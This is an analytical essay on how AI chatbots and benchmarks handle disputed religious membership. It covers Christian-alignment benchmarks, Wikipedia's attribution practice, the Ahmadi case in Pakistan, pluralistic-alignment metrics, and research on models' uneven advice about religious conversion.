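The label "Christian" can also mislead. A school run by Latter-day Saints might choose a tutoring model by its "Christian" score without learning that the definition excludes them. TrueCatholic AI's *Catholic Faithfulness Index* (2026) has a more specific title, which identifies the church whose teaching it applies. The vendor also discloses that it ranks its own product and says it publishes every question and rubric. Gloo does not release its full question set or the models' answers, so outsiders can't check whether the tuning that improved its own models drew on the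 test. In AI and Faith's *Thoughts for Christians Building LLM Standards and Benchmarks*, the evangelical computer scientist Marcus Schwarting warns against tuning models on the test.

A defender could reply that the word "Christian" is part of the declared standpoint. People who think the creed states the minimum of Christianity are sincere when they use the word that way. If they had to write "Nicene" instead, they would be writing as though they shared the Latter-day Saints' view that this minimum is open to question. I think this reply works for what a church or ministry publishes in its own name.

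The declaration works less well once a company acts on the scores, because the company's users never see it. The Gospel Coalition recommends that AI systems answer questions about a religion from "the consensus of its adherents". If a developer took the benchmark as a guide to that consensus and trained a model to score above 80, the model would give users a Protestant account of salvation as the Christian one, although most of the world's Christians are not Protestants. The Gospel Coalition also warns in the same report that language models mistake common opinions for true ones, which is a reason to doubt whether consensus is the standard it wants.

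### The charge of procedural secularism

Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "procedural secularism", a pattern of answers that avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and well-being first, and relies on the language of therapy or moral consensus. One of their examples is an answer that recommends forgiveness for the user's own healing and suggests keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. Another tells a successful but unhappy person to find purpose by reflecting on his values. These answers fit the description, and they make moral assumptions. The first treats forgiveness as a form of self-care, while someone who believes that God commands forgiveness would consider it a duty.

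The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the examples. The Christian criteria give points for Christian reasoning, which the questions don't call for, so an answer that suits a general audience will tend to lose points whatever its outlook. Advice from a rabbi, which isn't secular, would probably lose points too. To show that the models lean towards secularism in particular, researchers would have to score the same answers by Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and openly secular criteria and compare the drops. Skytland and colleagues list such comparisons as future work.

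They also say that an answer can score well without citing the Bible if it implicitly reflects Christian moral reasoning. But they list "implicit alignment", meaning agreement with Christian values without theological grounding, as a shortcoming. Some of the drop may therefore reflect missing religious vocabulary more than different moral advice.

The test also does not show that models cannot reason as Christians. The paper acknowledges that they can produce confessional answers on request and leaves open how much a Christian instruction would raise their scores. The Gospel Coalition says that every system it tested in 2025 could score 100 if the user named a creed and tradition. In the 2026 edition, Graham and Noble asked models questions such as whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse agrees to it, with and without the words "in Christianity". Adding those words raised the average ethics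 score from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5, so most of the shortfall on those questions came from the models' default answers. Gloo's claim in its announcement that leading models are "not equipped to handle Christian concepts" goes well beyond this evidence.

The paper also doesn't establish what causes the gap. Skytland and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards safety and broad acceptability. That is plausible, but they compared finished models. They would need to test the same model before and after such training to separate the training's effect from that of the text the model learned from.

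Even if the charge is right, it doesn't settle what a model should say to someone whose religion it doesn't know. The paper's high-scoring answer about purpose tells the user his purpose comes from who God made him to be. An atheist or a Buddhist asking the same question would have as much reason to object to that answer as a Christian has to object to the journal and the therapist. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that a group of university researchers has a more modest aim. They want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming the user wants it.

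## Attributing views to named factions

A chatbot that doesn't know a user's religion can still tell her whose answer it is giving. It can write "Hanafi jurists hold" instead of "Islam says", or "Israel's Chief Rabbinate requires" instead of "Judaism requires". This practice, called attribution, presents a view as a named faction's rather than the whole tradition's. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have followed a rule of this kind since 2001.

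### Wikipedia's policy

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and avoid implying that any of them is correct. It does not assume that there is one unbiased standpoint. In practice, editors name in the text whoever holds a contested opinion. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, advised them to write "about what people believe, rather than what is so", and argued that what people believe is a matter of objective fact. An editor later quoted his advice in *Neutral point of view/Archive 41*, an archive of the policy's discussion page.

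Editors also have to decide how much space to give each view. Under the rule of due weight, they allot space in proportion to a view's prominence in published, reliable sources, rather than its number of believers. They usually leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles, whether or not those views are true. The Zahiri school of Islamic law has almost no living followers, but historians still study it, so editors could give it a paragraph while leaving out a larger movement of unpublished preachers.

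Under due weight, deciding who belongs to a tradition therefore means deciding which sources are reliable. In September 2022, according to *Neutral point of view/Archive 61*, one editor tried to specify that only prominence "in reliable sources" counts, because unreliable sources have no weight. Another editor undid the change, arguing that a viewpoint's prominence doesn't depend on whether some editors call it reliable.

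The choice of sources can matter a great deal for a religion. In 2017 an editor complained that the article on the Four Noble Truths, a central Buddhist teaching, relied too much on scholarly sources, which the editor considered mistaken, and excluded traditional views. According to *Dispute resolution noticeboard/Archive 151* (2017), the discussion made little progress, and a volunteer advised the participants to try formal mediation or the noticeboard for disputes about sources. Editors can prefer academic books without taking a view of Buddhism, because university presses check what they publish. But this preference suits Buddhists who accept modern historical scholarship better than those who think monastic teachers understand the truths best.

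### The Ahmadi leader and Pakistan's regulator

In December 2020 Pakistan's internet regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, complained about Wikipedia articles "portraying Mirza Masroor Ahmad as a Muslim", DW reported. Masroor Ahmad leads the larger branch of the Ahmadis, whom Pakistan's constitution classifies as non-Muslims. The regulator also objected to Google search results that associated him with the phrase "present khalifa of Islam", according to Dawn's *PTA issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for 'disseminating sacrilegious content'*. *Khalifa*, or caliph, is the title of Muhammad's successors as leaders of the Muslims.

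In February 2023 the regulator blocked all of Wikipedia in Pakistan over "sacrilegious content", and officials reversed the decision a few days later. Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content* notes that the regulator never identified the entries it objected to. The articles about Masroor Ahmad may have been among them, but nobody has confirmed it.

Attribution easily resolves the complaint about the search results. "Ahmadis regard Masroor Ahmad as the caliph" is true whoever is right about the caliphate. The complaint that articles portrayed him as a Muslim is harder to resolve, because a writer can take a side through ordinary phrases without noticing. "Ahmadis and other Muslims" implies that Ahmadis are Muslims, and "Ahmadis and Muslims" implies that they are not. JURIST's *Pakistan regulatory body issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for ‘disseminating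 sacrilegious content’* (2020) contrasts Ahmadis with "mainstream Muslims", which suggests that they are Muslims outside the mainstream. A writer can avoid all three phrases by contrasting Ahmadis with Sunnis and Shi'is. Even so, a carefully attributed article would probably not have satisfied the regulator, because Pakistani law had already declared Ahmadis non-Muslim and the regulator was objecting to a contrary verdict.

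### What attribution avoids

The argument against neutral boundaries depends on the claim that a membership rule must decide each disputed case, but an answer that attributes each view to the faction holding it doesn't have to. For example, both the Chief Rabbi's office and M's community could accept the sentence "The Chief Rabbi's office did not recognise M as Jewish, but his own community did" as true, because it leaves open whether M is Jewish.

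Attribution also removes the contradiction Asad found in believing every Muslim about what Islam is. Some Muslims say that praying at saints' tombs is part of Islam and others say it isn't, and a chatbot can report both views without contradicting itself. It can also report what strict factions say about their neighbours, which Asad objected would be ignored if Muslims were believed only about their own practices.

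Naming a group's opponents also limits the harm of calling the group disputed. Readers will judge the group differently if they learn that one rival preacher rejects it than if they learn that nearly every Muslim authority does.

None of this helps the city clerk, who still has to fill the council seat.

Wales's reason for attribution is also weaker than it looks, because people can dispute what a faction believes as well as what a tradition teaches. The statement "Orthodox rabbis require converts to live by strict ultra-Orthodox standards" would have been false of Ahavat HaGer, the private court that converted Rosanie Michal Reyes. Deobandis and Barelvis in South Asia both follow the Hanafi school, yet in 1906 the founder of the Barelvi movement published a ruling declaring several leading Deobandis unbelievers. A writer who uses the phrase "Hanafi jurists hold" therefore still has to decide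 who counts as a Hanafi jurist.

A writer can respond by naming a narrower source, such as one court, council or scholar. Unlike the search for a first electorate in Punjab, this narrowing ends, because it eventually reaches a person or document that anyone can check. But a user who asked about Islam may then learn only what one mufti thinks.

### Choices that attribution leaves open

Somebody still has to choose which factions to list. An attributed answer that omits the Ahmadis gives no explicit verdict on them, but a reader who relies on it will not learn that their view exists. Every obvious order for the list also helps someone. Ordering by age favours old factions, ordering by size favours large ones, and alphabetical order puts Conservative Jews before Orthodox ones. An AI system could at least vary the order between users, which a printed encyclopedia cannot do.

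Giving two views equal space isn't obviously fair either, because it can mean padding one or cutting the other. A scholar who forbids all music can say so in a few words, while Qaradawi permits it with conditions about the lyrics, the performance and the company.

Factions also contain factions. If an answer about baptism gives one sentence each to Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Lutherans, Baptists and Pentecostals, Protestants get three sentences out of five. If Protestants get only one, it has to cover both Lutherans, who baptise infants, and Baptists, who don't. As with equal shares for schools of Islamic law, dividing a faction gives it more weight. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn of the same effect in AI systems that combine several components with equal weights.

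A partial remedy is to group factions by their answers to the question. For example, one sentence can say that Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Lutherans baptise infants, while Baptists and most Pentecostals baptise only believers. A church that splits without changing its practice then gets no extra space. This works when the answers fall into clear groups, but less well when factions agree on a ruling but think their reasons are what matters.

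#### Names and verbs

A faction's name can contain a claim that its rivals reject. In 2018 the president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints asked people to stop calling its members Mormons. The full name describes the organisation as Jesus's own church, which Christians who accept the Nicene Creed generally deny. "Mormon" isn't neutral either, because small polygamous groups that the church disowns also use it.

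Wikipedia's editors disagreed in 2009 about an article that began "The Roman Catholic Church, officially known as the Catholic Church". According to *Requests for mediation/Roman Catholic Church* (2009), the dispute seemed to come down to that phrase and the word "officially". Many Orthodox Christians and Anglicans also consider themselves catholic, since the creed refers to one catholic church. On a talk page archived as *Catholic Church/Page rename proposal/Archive 2* (2009), one editor argued that the church could choose its own name, while another cited the convention of using the most common one. After mediation, the editors agreed on "Catholic Church". Both arguments support that title, but they could support different names for a group whose critics outnumber it, such as the Ahmadis in Pakistan, where the most common name for them may well be the insulting "Qadianis".

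Using the name a group chooses for itself is therefore a mild form of self-identification and favours the group. It is still usually the better choice, because readers mostly treat names as labels. Few people conclude from the name "Orthodox Church" that all other churches are heretical. If the name itself is disputed, the writer can use it and say once who objects.

The verb in an attribution can also express doubt, as when a writer says that "Sunnis teach" but "Ahmadis claim". Pakistan's constitution refers to people "who call themselves 'Ahmadis'", which attributes even the name to them.

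#### Factions that deny being factions

An Orthodox rabbi might object to the sentence "Orthodox Jews hold that Jewish status passes through the mother." In his view, the rule is Jewish law and binds Reform Jews whether or not they accept it. Many Salafis say they follow no school or party and simply practise Islam as the first Muslims did. Attributing a view to such people presents them as one party among several, which matches how more inclusive factions see the tradition.

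A writer can include the wider claim in the attribution: "Orthodox rabbis hold that Jewish law, which they consider binding on every Jew, passes status through the mother." This describes the Orthodox view more accurately. The rabbi's objection remains, because he wanted the encyclopedia or the chatbot to say that the law *is* binding. But the writer hasn't denied that it is, and the rabbi can see that the writer doesn't endorse his opponents' claims either.

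The worst practice is to attribute only some of the views. "Islam forbids music, although Sufis permit it" presents the strict scholars' view as the position of Islam itself and the opposing view as merely that of the Sufis.

#### Whether to give numbers

If an answer lists a view held by a billion people beside one held by a thousand, readers may think the two are about equally common. Saying how many people hold each view prevents this. But counting them requires deciding whom to include, and a strict faction may reply that numbers have no bearing on what God requires.

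A numerical claim is safest when its truth doesn't depend on the boundary. "Most Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet" is true whether or not Ahmadis are counted as Muslims. But Barna's surveys could show a conservative majority among American evangelicals or no such majority, depending on how "evangelical" is defined. In such cases, a writer should give the definition with the figure or leave the figure out.

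### Three kinds of pluralism in AI

AI researchers have studied similar problems under the name "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect people's differing values. The table applies them to the question of what Islam says about music.

| Kind | What the model does | Its answer about music | What someone must decide first |
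|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | Describes the ban, the conditional permission and the use of music in worship | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully adopts a requested perspective | Answers as a Deobandi scholar would, if the user asks for that | Which perspectives to offer, and who represents them |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Tells some users that Islam forbids music and others that it doesn't | Which population to match |

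Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An attributed answer is a version of it that also names the people who hold each view. For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Evidence rarely settles what God requires, so whether a religious answer counts as reasonable usually depends on how many people agree with it, and that varies with the population. Most Ahmadis believe that a prophet came after Muhammad, but they are a very small part of any population that also includes Sunnis.

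Steerable pluralism suits a user who names her school. It doesn't require a boundary around Islam, but it still requires one around her school, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can obscure differences among the people they describe. Distributional pluralism is the least suitable here, because a model could perfectly match the distribution of views among the world's Muslims across many conversations while giving each user one unattributed opinion. It is more useful for tasks such as simulating a survey.

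In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) object that Overton pluralism reduces disagreement to a list of opinions. They would tie each view to a role, with its own authority, obligations and relation to other roles. This would improve many answers about religion. An Israeli couple planning a wedding needs to know that the Chief Rabbinate controls Jewish marriage in Israel, which they would not learn from a list of what three movements believe.

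### How well models present a range of views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured Overton pluralism with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions about values and politics. Each participant wrote their view on three questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike. The researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if the group holding it rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered on each question, averaged over the questions.

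The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The best answers from all eight combined covered only 0.69 of the viewpoints.

The score depends on whether every viewpoint counts equally. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the largest, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed view held by about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33, with equal weights and 0.66 with weights proportional to each viewpoint's supporters. The equal-weight score also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. If it had split the largest group in two and the answer had satisfied both halves, that score would have risen to 3/7, or 0.43, while the proportional score would have stayed at 0.66.

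This method usefully spares researchers from listing the factions, because participants sort themselves by voting. But to measure how well a model covers views *within* Islam, researchers would need a rule for recruiting Muslims. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that measured the range of views across a whole population, and none that did so for a country or a subgroup. Their search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that little is known about how well models cover the range of views within a religion.

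A single score also doesn't show which factions are missing. Two models could both cover four factions out of five, with one omitting the Zaydis and the other the Hanafis. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) similarly criticizes existing studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing the specific topics that models leave out.

Coverage is also easy to raise by listing more views, including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the listed views that people really hold:

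Coverage = (real views listed) ÷ (all real views)

Validity = (real views listed) ÷ (all views listed)

If Muslims hold five views on a question and a model lists six, of which four are real, its coverage is 4/5 and its validity is 4/6. When an answer attributes views to schools, a view credited to the wrong school should count as invalid. Models made many errors about schools in tests on Islamic law.

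#### Approval from both sides

Longer lists may also please readers less. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. An answer with one short paragraph for each side came closest most often. On average, the two sides' approval of this answer differed by less than five points, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side.

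This suggests that people will accept a fair report of views they reject, which is encouraging for attribution. But Stray and colleagues studied issues with two sides, such as whether abortion should be legal, and neither side denies that the people on the other are Americans. They also note that adding one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval. A Sunni who thinks that Ahmadis are impostors might dislike an answer for mentioning them at all, even if it described his own view fairly.

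The user's own remarks can also narrow the range of views a model presents. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives once the user had revealed a belief. If the same happens with religion, a user who mentions that she is a Salafi will hear less about Sufis, even when she asks what Muslims in general think.

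In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) want models to keep disagreement visible within each conversation. One of their proposals, scoping, is that a model should mark the limits and partiality of any view it states, whether its own or the user's. If the view is one of several reasonable ones, the model should say so. Calling the views reasonable goes too far for a religious boundary, because a strict faction denies that its rivals' views are reasonable. The model can instead name who holds the view, which marks its partiality without judging the alternatives.

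### One question answered three ways

Suppose a user asks, "Who is the caliph of Islam today?" The table gives three possible answers.

| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed | Islam has had no caliph since Turkey abolished the caliphate in 1924. | 12 |
| Attributed to two factions | Most Sunnis have recognised no caliph since Turkey abolished the caliphate in 1924. Most Ahmadis recognise Mirza Masroor Ahmad, their leader since 2003. | 23 |
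| Attributed, with the dispute over membership | The same two sentences, and then: Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but most Sunni and Shi'i authorities say they are not, mainly because most Ahmadis regard their founder as a prophet. | 47 |

The unattributed answer, that Islam has had no caliph since 1924, is short and would satisfy most people who ask. But it is wrong if Ahmadis are Muslims and they are right about their caliph. It also implies that Islam as a whole had a caliph until 1924, although most Shi'is never accepted the Ottoman caliphs as their religious leaders.

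The answer that attributes views to two factions is nearly twice as long, and each of its sentences is true on any view of who is a Muslim. The word "most" before "Ahmadis" is necessary because the smaller Lahore branch split off in 1914, partly over the authority of the founder's successors. However, the user asked about Islam, so mentioning Ahmadis suggests that they belong to it, and a Sunni reader who denies this could fairly object that the answer assumes it.

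Stating the dispute removes that suggestion but doubles the length again. It also treats Ahmadis differently from Sunnis, whose membership the answer doesn't question. There is a reason for the difference, since far more authorities reject Ahmadis. But if a chatbot repeats the sentence in every answer about Ahmadis, even ones about their schools or hospitals, Ahmadis will constantly read that other people don't consider them Muslims. The dispute belongs in an answer when the question depends on it.

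All three versions are incomplete, because supporters of Islamic State, the militant group that declared its own caliphate in 2014, also recognise a caliph. A developer might leave them out because they are few, or because naming their leader could help the group. If she leaves them out because they are few, she would need to treat other small groups the same way.

Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong. If a model gets each attributed claim right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, an answer with two claims is entirely right 81% of the time and an answer with five 59%. Training can reduce the extra length. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to cover several perspectives concisely wrote much shorter answers than ordinary models that had no length limit.

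#### When there is room for one sentence

A voice assistant or a search result may have room for only one sentence. If the question is who the caliph is, that sentence could be "Most Muslims recognise no caliph today, though most Ahmadis recognise Mirza Masroor Ahmad." At 13 words, it is one word longer than the unattributed answer. The first half is true whether or not Ahmadis are Muslims, because they are too few to affect the majority. The sentence leaves out the dispute over membership, which the user can ask about next.

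Some questions have no majority view that holds wherever the boundary is drawn, and developers may not know what the majority thinks. An answer can then name the main positions and some of their holders, as in "Many Salafi and Deobandi scholars forbid music, while many Sufi orders use it in worship." This is more useful than "Muslims disagree about music" because it gives the user names to look up. If she has already said which school she follows, the answer should give that school's view and name the school.

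Sometimes a user asks directly about a disputed membership. A user who asks whether Ahmadis are Muslims, for example, can get an accurate answer in one sentence: "Ahmadis say they are, but most Sunni and Shi'i authorities say they are not."

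## Even-handedness and transparency as aims for AI

Attribution helps a chatbot word a contested claim, but the developer still has to choose which factions to mention, how much to say about each and when to add that some people dispute a group's membership. If she cannot make these choices neutrally, she could aim for something weaker, such as treating the factions fairly or publishing her choices so that others can object to them.

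### Fairness by weighing claims

In *Justice as evenhandedness*, an essay adapted from his book *Culture, Citizenship, and Community* (2000), the political theorist Joseph Carens describes two ideas of fairness. In the first, the state treats people fairly by ignoring their particular identities and not interfering in their culture. In the second, officials learn as much as they can about who people are and what they care about, and then balance their claims. Carens calls the second idea evenhandedness and, unlike Patten, treats it as an alternative to neutrality.

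Under evenhandedness, officials give each claim "appropriate weight", which need not be equal weight. Carens thinks history, numbers and the importance of a claim to the people who make it all matter. One of his examples is the custom of making Sunday the common day off, which suits Christians. A neutral state might move the day off to Wednesday, which has no religious significance. Carens objects that this would make Christians worse off and nobody better off. He would keep Sunday and guarantee time off to people who worship on other days.

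The example is easier than a boundary dispute, because Christians lose little when a Muslim colleague takes Friday off. With the council seat, the larger congregation does lose something when the smaller one gets in. To be evenhanded, the city clerk should consider things like how much each congregation cares about the seat, but she has no formula for deciding. Carens accepts that people will dispute what counts as evenhanded, and he has no general theory of when a state should prefer evenhandedness to neutrality.

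Unlike the clerk, who has a single seat to award, a chatbot can cover several groups in one answer. In a general answer about Christianity and medicine, it could reasonably say more about Catholics than about any small denomination. It should still mention that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, because that teaching matters so much to them and to their doctors.

### Getting closer to neutrality

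In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that neutrality is unattainable but keep it as a goal. They argue that a moderate position is still a position, that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger, and that training data and human feedback are biased. These arguments mostly concern what a model says and its effects. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

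They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system and one to all the systems on the market. The table applies them to the question "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?"

| Technique | What would happen | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user keeps whatever view she already had |
| Avoidance | The model describes the church's history instead | The choice of facts can hint at an answer |
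| Reasonable pluralism | The model gives the church's view and its critics' | Someone decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as one-sided | The answer may still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | The answer may be one-sided for everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets the answer that fits her own views | Users don't meet the opposing view |
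| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The answers stay the same |
| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer models with different leanings | A small faction may have no model that suits it |

Fisher and colleagues borrow from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That is plausible, but measuring how far an answer is from neutral requires first deciding what a neutral answer would be. IslamicMMLU, for example, uses 25% per school as its neutral baseline.

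Fisher and colleagues had to make a similar decision when they tested models. They thought models should answer questions about universal human rights directly, so they faulted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for presenting several views on 69% of them. Their standard, which many readers will agree with, depends on a prior judgment about which questions are open.

### Asking about conversion in both directions

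Researchers can look for unfair treatment by comparing a model's answers with each other, without defining a neutral answer. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) did this for religious conversion in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, which includes researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities.

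Twenty models received messages from someone who had belonged to one religion all his life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. Each model answered 182 questions, one for each ordered pair of 14 categories, so moving from Catholicism to Buddhism and moving from Buddhism to Catholicism were separate questions. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people checked 28 of the answers, and their scores agreed closely with GPT 5.4's. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the paper is inconsistent about whether GPT 5.4 rated that model's answers as more or less encouraging than people did.

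For each religion *r*, let J*ᵣ* be a model's average score for joining it and L*ᵣ* its average score for leaving it. The researchers measure a model's asymmetry by averaging the size of the gap between them:

Asymmetry = (1/14) × Σ |J*ᵣ* − L*ᵣ*|

A model has an asymmetry of zero whether it gives every move a 2 or every move a 6. David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, defends this way of judging models in an interview with Sinai and Synapses. He thinks a model could justifiably be cautious about every change of religion or supportive of every one, but not supportive of some and discouraging about others.

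Every model was uneven, and Grok 4.20 was the most uneven. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, meaning they encouraged people to join these religions more than to leave them. They did the opposite for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. All 20 models favoured Catholics and disfavoured Witnesses, but they differed on most other groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it, so the average across models makes the treatment of Buddhism look even. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion, while other developers' models tended to encourage it.

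#### When an uneven answer is fair

Israelsen and colleagues are more cautious than Wingate about calling the differences bias. They point out that some religions don't accept converts and some demand more than others. When a Protestant user was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT 5.4 warned him that Witnesses may shun members who leave. The answer scored 2, but it contains information that someone in his position would want. A developer who removed the warning to even out the scores would make the advice worse.

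On Carens's view, the warning is fair if the model gives similar warnings in similar cases. Some strictly Orthodox Jewish families cut off relatives who leave, and some countries punish people who leave Islam. To test the model, a researcher could ask it what happens to people who later leave each of the 14 groups, and check whether it describes the consequences equally frankly. A model could pass this test and still have uneven scores, because the consequences differ between groups.

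#### The list of religions

Equal treatment also depends on which groups the researchers compare. The study sorts its 14 categories as follows.

| Heading | Categories |
|---|---|
| Judaism | Jews, as a single category |
| Christian | Catholics, evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants |
| Muslim | Sunnis and Shi'is |
| Minority religions | Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and Bahá'ís |
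| Dharmic | Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs |
| Unaffiliated | Agnostics and atheists |

Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses consider themselves Christians, but the table lists them elsewhere. Five of the six researchers work at Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saints' church owns, so hostility probably isn't the reason. They may have meant only to group small religions together, but Judaism has its own heading even though there are fewer Jews in the world than Latter-day Saints, by the church's count of its members.

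The researchers left out Eastern Orthodox Christians and historically Black Protestants to avoid giving Christianity too much weight. They divided Islam into its two largest branches, which lets them test a move from Sunni to Shi'i Islam, but they have no category for Ibadis or Ahmadis. They did not divide Judaism, so the study can't show whether a model encourages Reform Jews to become Orthodox more than it encourages Orthodox Jews to become Reform. It also treats a change from Jewish to atheist as a conversion, although many Jews are atheists and under halacha a Jew who stops believing is still a Jew.

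The list also affects the scores of the groups on it. Each answer about moving from A to B counts towards B's joining score and A's leaving score, so the gaps J*ᵣ* − L*ᵣ* must add up to zero across the list. If a model disfavours one group, others will appear favoured. Suppose a model gives a 2 to any move towards the Witnesses, a 6 to any move away from them and a 4 to everything else. The Witnesses' gap is 2 − 6 = −4. For each of the other 13 groups, the average is (12 × 4 + 6) ÷ 13, or about 4.15, for joining and (12 × 4 + 2) ÷ 13, or about 3.85, for leaving. All 13 seem slightly favoured, though the model treats them alike and their gaps would all be zero if the Witnesses were not on the list.

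Israelsen and colleagues report that the overall pattern persisted when they varied the pairs, so the list probably doesn't explain their main results. But a small preference for one religion may partly reflect which other religions they included.

### What a developer would have to disclose

Since someone has to draw up the list, a developer could at least disclose how she did it. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) studies AI for city planning, where designers must decide what counts as a "safe" or "inclusive" street. He accepts that they will have to reject some people's claims, but proposes that each rejection come with a statement of the excluded claim, the reason for excluding it, a record of who had the authority to decide, a record of any dissent if preserving it is safe, and a route for appeal or revision.

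*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines 25 statements recording decisions about content. All 25 identify who or what made the decision, but none names a way to challenge it, and 20 don't indicate what the decision leaves open. The last omission matters for religion because when a developer leaves a group out of a short answer, readers may take that as a ruling that the group doesn't belong to the tradition.

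The main public documents on how AI models should behave contain little guidance on religion. Wingate says in the interview that Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec "don't mention religion at all". *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker and safer claim that the two documents contain "almost no mentions" of it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Its second version included rules to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model could apply both rules to religion and still have no guidance on whether Latter-day Saints belong in an answer about Christians.

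In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for example in its system cards (reports published with new models). That promise is useful only where Anthropic has stated an intention. If a company has never decided how its model should describe disputed members of a tradition, there is no intention for the model's descriptions to depart from.

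#### A sample statement

Here is what a developer might publish about one decision concerning Christianity. It follows Mushkani's list and adds a line on what the decision leaves open.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Decision | When a user wants a short answer about what Christians believe about God, our assistant says that most Christians believe in one God in three persons. |
| Excluded claim | Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and some other groups call themselves Christians and reject this doctrine. Short answers leave out their beliefs. Longer answers include them under each group's name. |
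| Reason | A short answer has room for one view. Ours is true whether or not these groups are Christian. |
| Who decided | Our policy team, after consulting two Catholic, two Orthodox and three Protestant scholars. We did not consult a Latter-day Saint or a Witness. |
| Dissent | One scholar wanted short answers to add that some Christians disagree. |
| What this leaves open | We take no position on whether these groups are Christian. |
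| Appeal | Anyone may object using our public form. A named editor will reply within 30 days, and we will publish the objection and the reply. |

The line about who decided is probably the most useful to a critic. Gloo declares that its benchmark follows the Nicene Creed, but Latter-day Saints can't learn from that whether anyone consulted them. From this line they would learn that nobody did, and they could ask the developer to consult them.

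Consulting more people helps only up to a point. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and acknowledges that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. For a question about Christianity, a developer would also have to decide how many reviewers should be Christians, which requires deciding who counts as a Christian.

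### Disclosure does not remove a bias

A developer could publish the sample statement without changing any answers. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when the people knew about the bias. They recommend a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings and their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries. They leave open who should decide what goes on the labels.

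Pakistan's definition of a Muslim shows how little disclosure can achieve by itself. The constitution makes clear whom it excludes and why, and it is well known that parliament made the decision. The definition would meet most of Mushkani's requirements, yet its clarity does not help Ahmadis, who have no realistic chance of changing it.

Mushkani similarly distinguishes disclosure from authority, since a developer may publish the categories her model uses without giving anyone the power to revise them. In his terms, consultation only lets people speak, a right of appeal obliges a named person to respond, and a veto lets people stop a release. The sample statement offers an appeal. A veto for every group would let those already consulted keep others out, as at Amman.

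*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that publishing a full specification is of little use unless OpenAI commits to keep publishing it, because otherwise the company could start keeping the real one secret without breaking any promise.

### Very small and violent factions

Suppose a man with three followers announces that he is Jesus returned. A developer can leave him out of a model's general answers about Christianity because, on Carens's view, the number of followers matters. If a user asks about him by name, the answer can include his claims. The developer treats him fairly as long as she treats other groups of that size the same way.

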